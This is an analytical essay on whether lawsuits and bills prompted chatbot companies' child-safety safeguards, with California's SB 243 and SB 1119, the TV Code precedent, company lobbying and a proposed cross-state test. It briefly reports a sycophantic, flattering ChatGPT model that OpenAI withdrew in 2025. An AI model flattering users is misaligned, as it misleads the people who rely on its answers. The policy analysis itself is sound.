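The US Television Code, which the National Association of Broadcasters ran from 1952 to 1983, is a rare example of an industry code that lasted for decades. It restricted profanity, cruelty and illicit sex, and limited the minutes of advertising per hour. About two thirds of stations subscribed at first. The association checked programmes twice a year and could expel a station, which would then lose the right to show the code's Seal of Good Practice.

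Broadcasters wrote the code partly to avoid a government advisory board that a senator had proposed, and they amended it after congressional hearings and a scandal over rigged quiz shows. In 1973, after pressure from the campaign group Action for Children's Television, they limited advertising in children's programmes to twelve minutes an hour.

Fear of government was probably not the only reason the code lasted. Anyone with a television could see a breach, whereas a chatbot's conversations are private, and competing stations sent most of the complaint letters about breaches. Stations may also have profited from the limits on advertising, which looked like their most expensive promise. The Justice Department later alleged that the limits drove up the price of advertising time by restricting its supply.

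Legal action also ended the code. In 1976 a federal judge ruled that the Family Viewing Hour, an early-evening slot meant to be suitable for children, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The association then suspended its standards for programmes. The Justice Department sued in 1979 over the limits on advertising, and the association agreed to abolish them after losing part of the case in 1982. It dropped the rest of the code the next year, and the networks wrote their own codes.

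Television stations, unlike chatbot companies, need a federal licence, so the government could threaten their licences throughout the code's life. But the code's end is still relevant to proposals for shared industry standards. If the largest chatbot companies agreed to limit advertising or teenagers' hours of use, a competition authority might object, even if their reasons were good. A company that adopted the same limit alone would avoid that risk but would lose users to rivals.

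### Lining up the dates

*SB 1119* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, presents several companies' safeguards as responses to lawsuits and growing concern about children. The table pairs each of the main safeguards since 2025 with a legal event close to it in time. The bill dates come from LegiScan's *CA SB1119*, the legislative record of what became Adam's Law.

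| Safeguard | Date | Nearby legal event |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws its flattering model and promises tests for sycophancy | April and May 2025 | None aimed at sycophancy |
| Break reminders in ChatGPT | 4 August 2025 | California was considering SB 243, which later required them for minors |
| Meta tells its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | August 2025 | Senators and attorneys general demanded answers that month |
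| OpenAI announces parental controls | 2 September 2025 | Adam Raine's parents had sued about a week earlier |
| Meta announces parental controls for its AI characters | 17 October 2025 | Newsom had signed SB 243 four days earlier |
| OpenAI retrains ChatGPT on delusions, self-harm and emotional reliance | October 2025 | Newsom signed SB 243 that month |
| Character.AI announces its ban on open-ended chat for minors | 29 October 2025 | Several families were suing |
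| Trusted Contact for adult ChatGPT users | May 2026 | A father had sued Google over his adult son's death in March |
| ChatGPT for Teens | 18 August 2026 | The Assembly had amended SB 1119 the day before |
| ChatGPT's alerts about eating disorders | 10 September 2026 | Newsom signed SB 1119 that day |

OpenAI's parental controls best fit the view that legal threats produced the safeguards. The lawsuit named OpenAI and concerned a teenager, and the company's response gave parents new powers. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* described measures like these as a possible attempt to ward off federal regulation. But OpenAI probably didn't design the controls in a week. The lawsuit may have affected when OpenAI announced them, or how quickly it finished them, more than whether it built them.

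Several safeguards count against the view that legal pressure was responsible. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model in April 2025 in response to ridicule from users, and this episode led it to promise to test for sycophancy. Anthropic had been testing for sycophancy since 2022, before these lawsuits. OpenAI introduced break reminders three weeks before the Raines sued, although the pending California bill could have influenced them.

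The content of a safeguard can be as useful as its date in judging whether legal pressure produced it. OpenAI's October 2025 update trained the default model to discourage emotional reliance in adults, but SB 243's protections for adults concern suicide, self-harm and whether a user might mistake the chatbot for a person. No lawsuit or law required Trusted Contact either. However, lawsuits over adults' deaths were already under way, and a company's lawyers might well recommend a safeguard that no statute mentions.

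### Why the sequence doesn't show the cause

By September 2026 legal events were so common that a safeguard could easily have followed one by chance. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits over harms from chatbots. If lawyers had filed them on random days over the roughly 700 days since Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a safeguard announced on a random day would have had a 78% chance of following at least one lawsuit within two weeks. Lawyers often file several together, but even if the lawsuits came in only 25 batches, the chance would be 39%. Bills make such coincidences more likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) was tracking bills in 34 states early in the year.

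Coincidental timing is less of a concern for the parental controls, because lawsuits were still rare in August 2025. It is a serious concern for the eating disorder alerts, which went live on the day Newsom signed Adam's Law. OpenAI had announced the alerts more than three weeks earlier, so the signing can't have caused the announcement.

A death can also prompt both a lawsuit and a safeguard, and the company might have added the safeguard even if nobody had sued. Conversely, legal pressure may have caused a safeguard that came before a law, because a company that expects a law may act months before legislators vote.

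A failed bill is more informative, because if the threat of legislation produces safeguards, companies should relax them once the threat passes. On 13 October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. Within two days OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. But his plan didn't concern the children the bill was meant to protect, and Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI added protections over the next three weeks.

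The veto removed only some of the legal pressure. Newsom had signed SB 243 a few hours earlier and promised to work on another bill the following year, and the families' lawsuits continued. The protections added that month are therefore only weak evidence against the view that legal pressure produced the safeguards. A year in which bills, ballot measures and lawsuits all failed would be a much better test.

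### California's two chatbot laws

SB 243, which Newsom signed instead, requires operators to have a protocol for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts, and to publish its details online. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

The requirement to publish a protocol took effect in January 2026, so companies may have made some of their disclosures around then to comply. Anthropic published its test results on suicide and self-harm in December 2025. That same month, 42 attorneys general wrote to Anthropic and twelve other companies, asking for sixteen measures against sycophantic and delusional answers. They wanted companies to recall products they couldn't fix and to keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. Outsiders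 can't tell whether Anthropic had planned to publish its results anyway.

TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, said in 2026 that early versions of SB 243 included outside audits, which legislators removed after the industry objected to the burden and to disclosing confidential information. TechNet was objecting to audits again at the time. It had also campaigned against AB 1064, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*.

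In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their competing proposals for a statewide vote into one measure. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the measure would have required age checks and parental controls, and banned simulated romance with children. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill. Other child safety groups criticized the measure. Children Now said it had "numerous loopholes", and critics published an open letter against letting OpenAI write its own rules. The two sponsors stopped their campaign, and legislators used the measure as a starting point for SB 1119.

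OpenAI wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119 on 28 August, the day the bill was last amended. The legislature passed it three days later, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

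| Subject | Draft of 25 June | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to parents | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any of several kinds of harm | For a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or when the operator knows the child has self-harmed |
| Romantic role-play with children | Not on the list of outputs to prevent | Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent it |
| Time limits | One hour per conversation and two hours a day by default | One hour per session and two hours a day by default |
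| Audits | Every year | Every two years |
| Punitive damages | Available to prosecutors and families | Removed |

Legislators strengthened the bill in one respect and weakened it in others. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that Altman sought to speak with the governor in the week of the final amendments. Those amendments narrowed families' right to sue, among other changes. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly. Nobody has shown that OpenAI obtained the change to the right to sue, and many other groups wanted it.

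### Binding rivals or weakening the rules

A firm that already has a safeguard can gain from a law that makes its rivals adopt one. In the earlier game between two firms, a large firm with a lot to lose in court kept its safeguard and earned 6, while a small rival dropped the safeguard and earned 11. If a law raises the small firm's expected loss from 1 to 5, that firm does better to keep the safeguard, and both firms earn 8, which is 2 a year more for the large firm.

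However, if the law also costs the large company 2 a year in audits and lawsuits, its gain disappears. A company that wants to bind its rivals therefore has a reason to weaken the parts that would change its own behaviour, so supporting a bill and trying to weaken it are often part of the same strategy.

OpenAI's position on SB 1119 partly fits this. The company already estimated users' ages and barred romantic role-play with teenagers, so the role-play provision that legislators added binds rivals that sell it but requires little change from OpenAI. But OpenAI (2026) argued in its letter that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations was integral to the teenage version. The June draft would have required companies to delete a child's chats within 48 hours unless a parent allowed the chatbot to remember them, and the final law still limits memory by default.

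But OpenAI also supported independent audits and a law that caps how long teenagers can use its product unless a parent changes the setting. A company that only wanted to weaken the rules would have sided with the trade associations that opposed the bill. However, the Senate had already passed the bill unanimously by July. OpenAI may have supported it because it couldn't expect to stop it, and a supporter usually has more influence over the details than an opponent.

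Google's lobbying looks more like an effort to weaken rules. NPR found that some state laws passed in 2026 exempt most of the most popular chatbots. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared six bills from early 2026 with a law that Oregon had just passed. The bills had much the same structure as the law but imposed narrower duties. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, which could exclude products from Google and Meta. All six limited the terms on which victims could sue companies and used careful wording about when a company must treat a user as a child.

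Google backed the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing in March. Google didn't answer Transformer's questions about who had written the exemptions. Such an exemption would cover companies that build a chatbot into a search engine or social network, but not those that sell a separate chatbot app, so it could both weaken the law and burden rivals.

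There are also reasonable arguments for some of the narrower wording. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said that Hawaii's rules on recognising minors could force companies to collect more personal data. That privacy concern is real, although OpenAI itself supported a duty to determine users' ages in California. In *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*, Google also asks for a federal law requiring chatbots to state that they aren't sentient and to direct users to help when they ask about self-harm.

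Companies can also support a law that adds real scrutiny. Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) reports that Anthropic backed bills to create a state registry of AI auditors who are financially independent of the companies they audit. A company that expects to pass such audits benefits when its rivals must undergo them too. Such a law can protect users even if the company's motive is selfish, so the law's final text matters more than why the company backed it.

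### A comparison that would settle more

The best evidence would come from testing the same chatbot in California, where a law applies, and in a state without a similar law. Testers could open identical teenage accounts in both states, follow the same scripts, and repeat the tests after July 2027, when most of the duties in Adam's Law begin.

Suppose that before July a chatbot ends a teenager's session after an hour in 10% of tests in both states, and that afterwards it does so in 95% of tests in California and 20% in the other state. The rate rose by 10 points in the state without a law, so the law would account for about 75 points of California's 85-point rise. With 200 sessions in each state, a gap of less than about ten points could easily be chance.

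A company might instead apply California's limits everywhere because a single product is cheaper to run. Testers would then find 95% in both states and could wrongly conclude that the law had done nothing. They could guard against this by also testing safeguards that no law requires. If the legally required safeguards improved sharply in every state in July 2027 while the others stayed the same, the California law would be the likely reason.

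Results from after a court struck down a law would be even more revealing, and courts may well strike one down. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) notes that many state laws on children's online safety have fallen to First Amendment challenges. It is unclear whether chatbot laws would too. In the Garcia case, a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's claim that the First Amendment protected it, but the case settled before a higher court could rule.

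If a company kept the two-hour limit for teenagers after such a ruling, with no replacement bill or lawsuit in prospect, the threat of law could not explain its decision. If it removed the limit but kept its crisis alerts, the law would mainly have been protecting the limit, the safeguard that reduces engagement. Either finding would require records of what the product did before the ruling. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests could provide some of these records, but testers would need to collect a full baseline for Adam's Law before July 2027.
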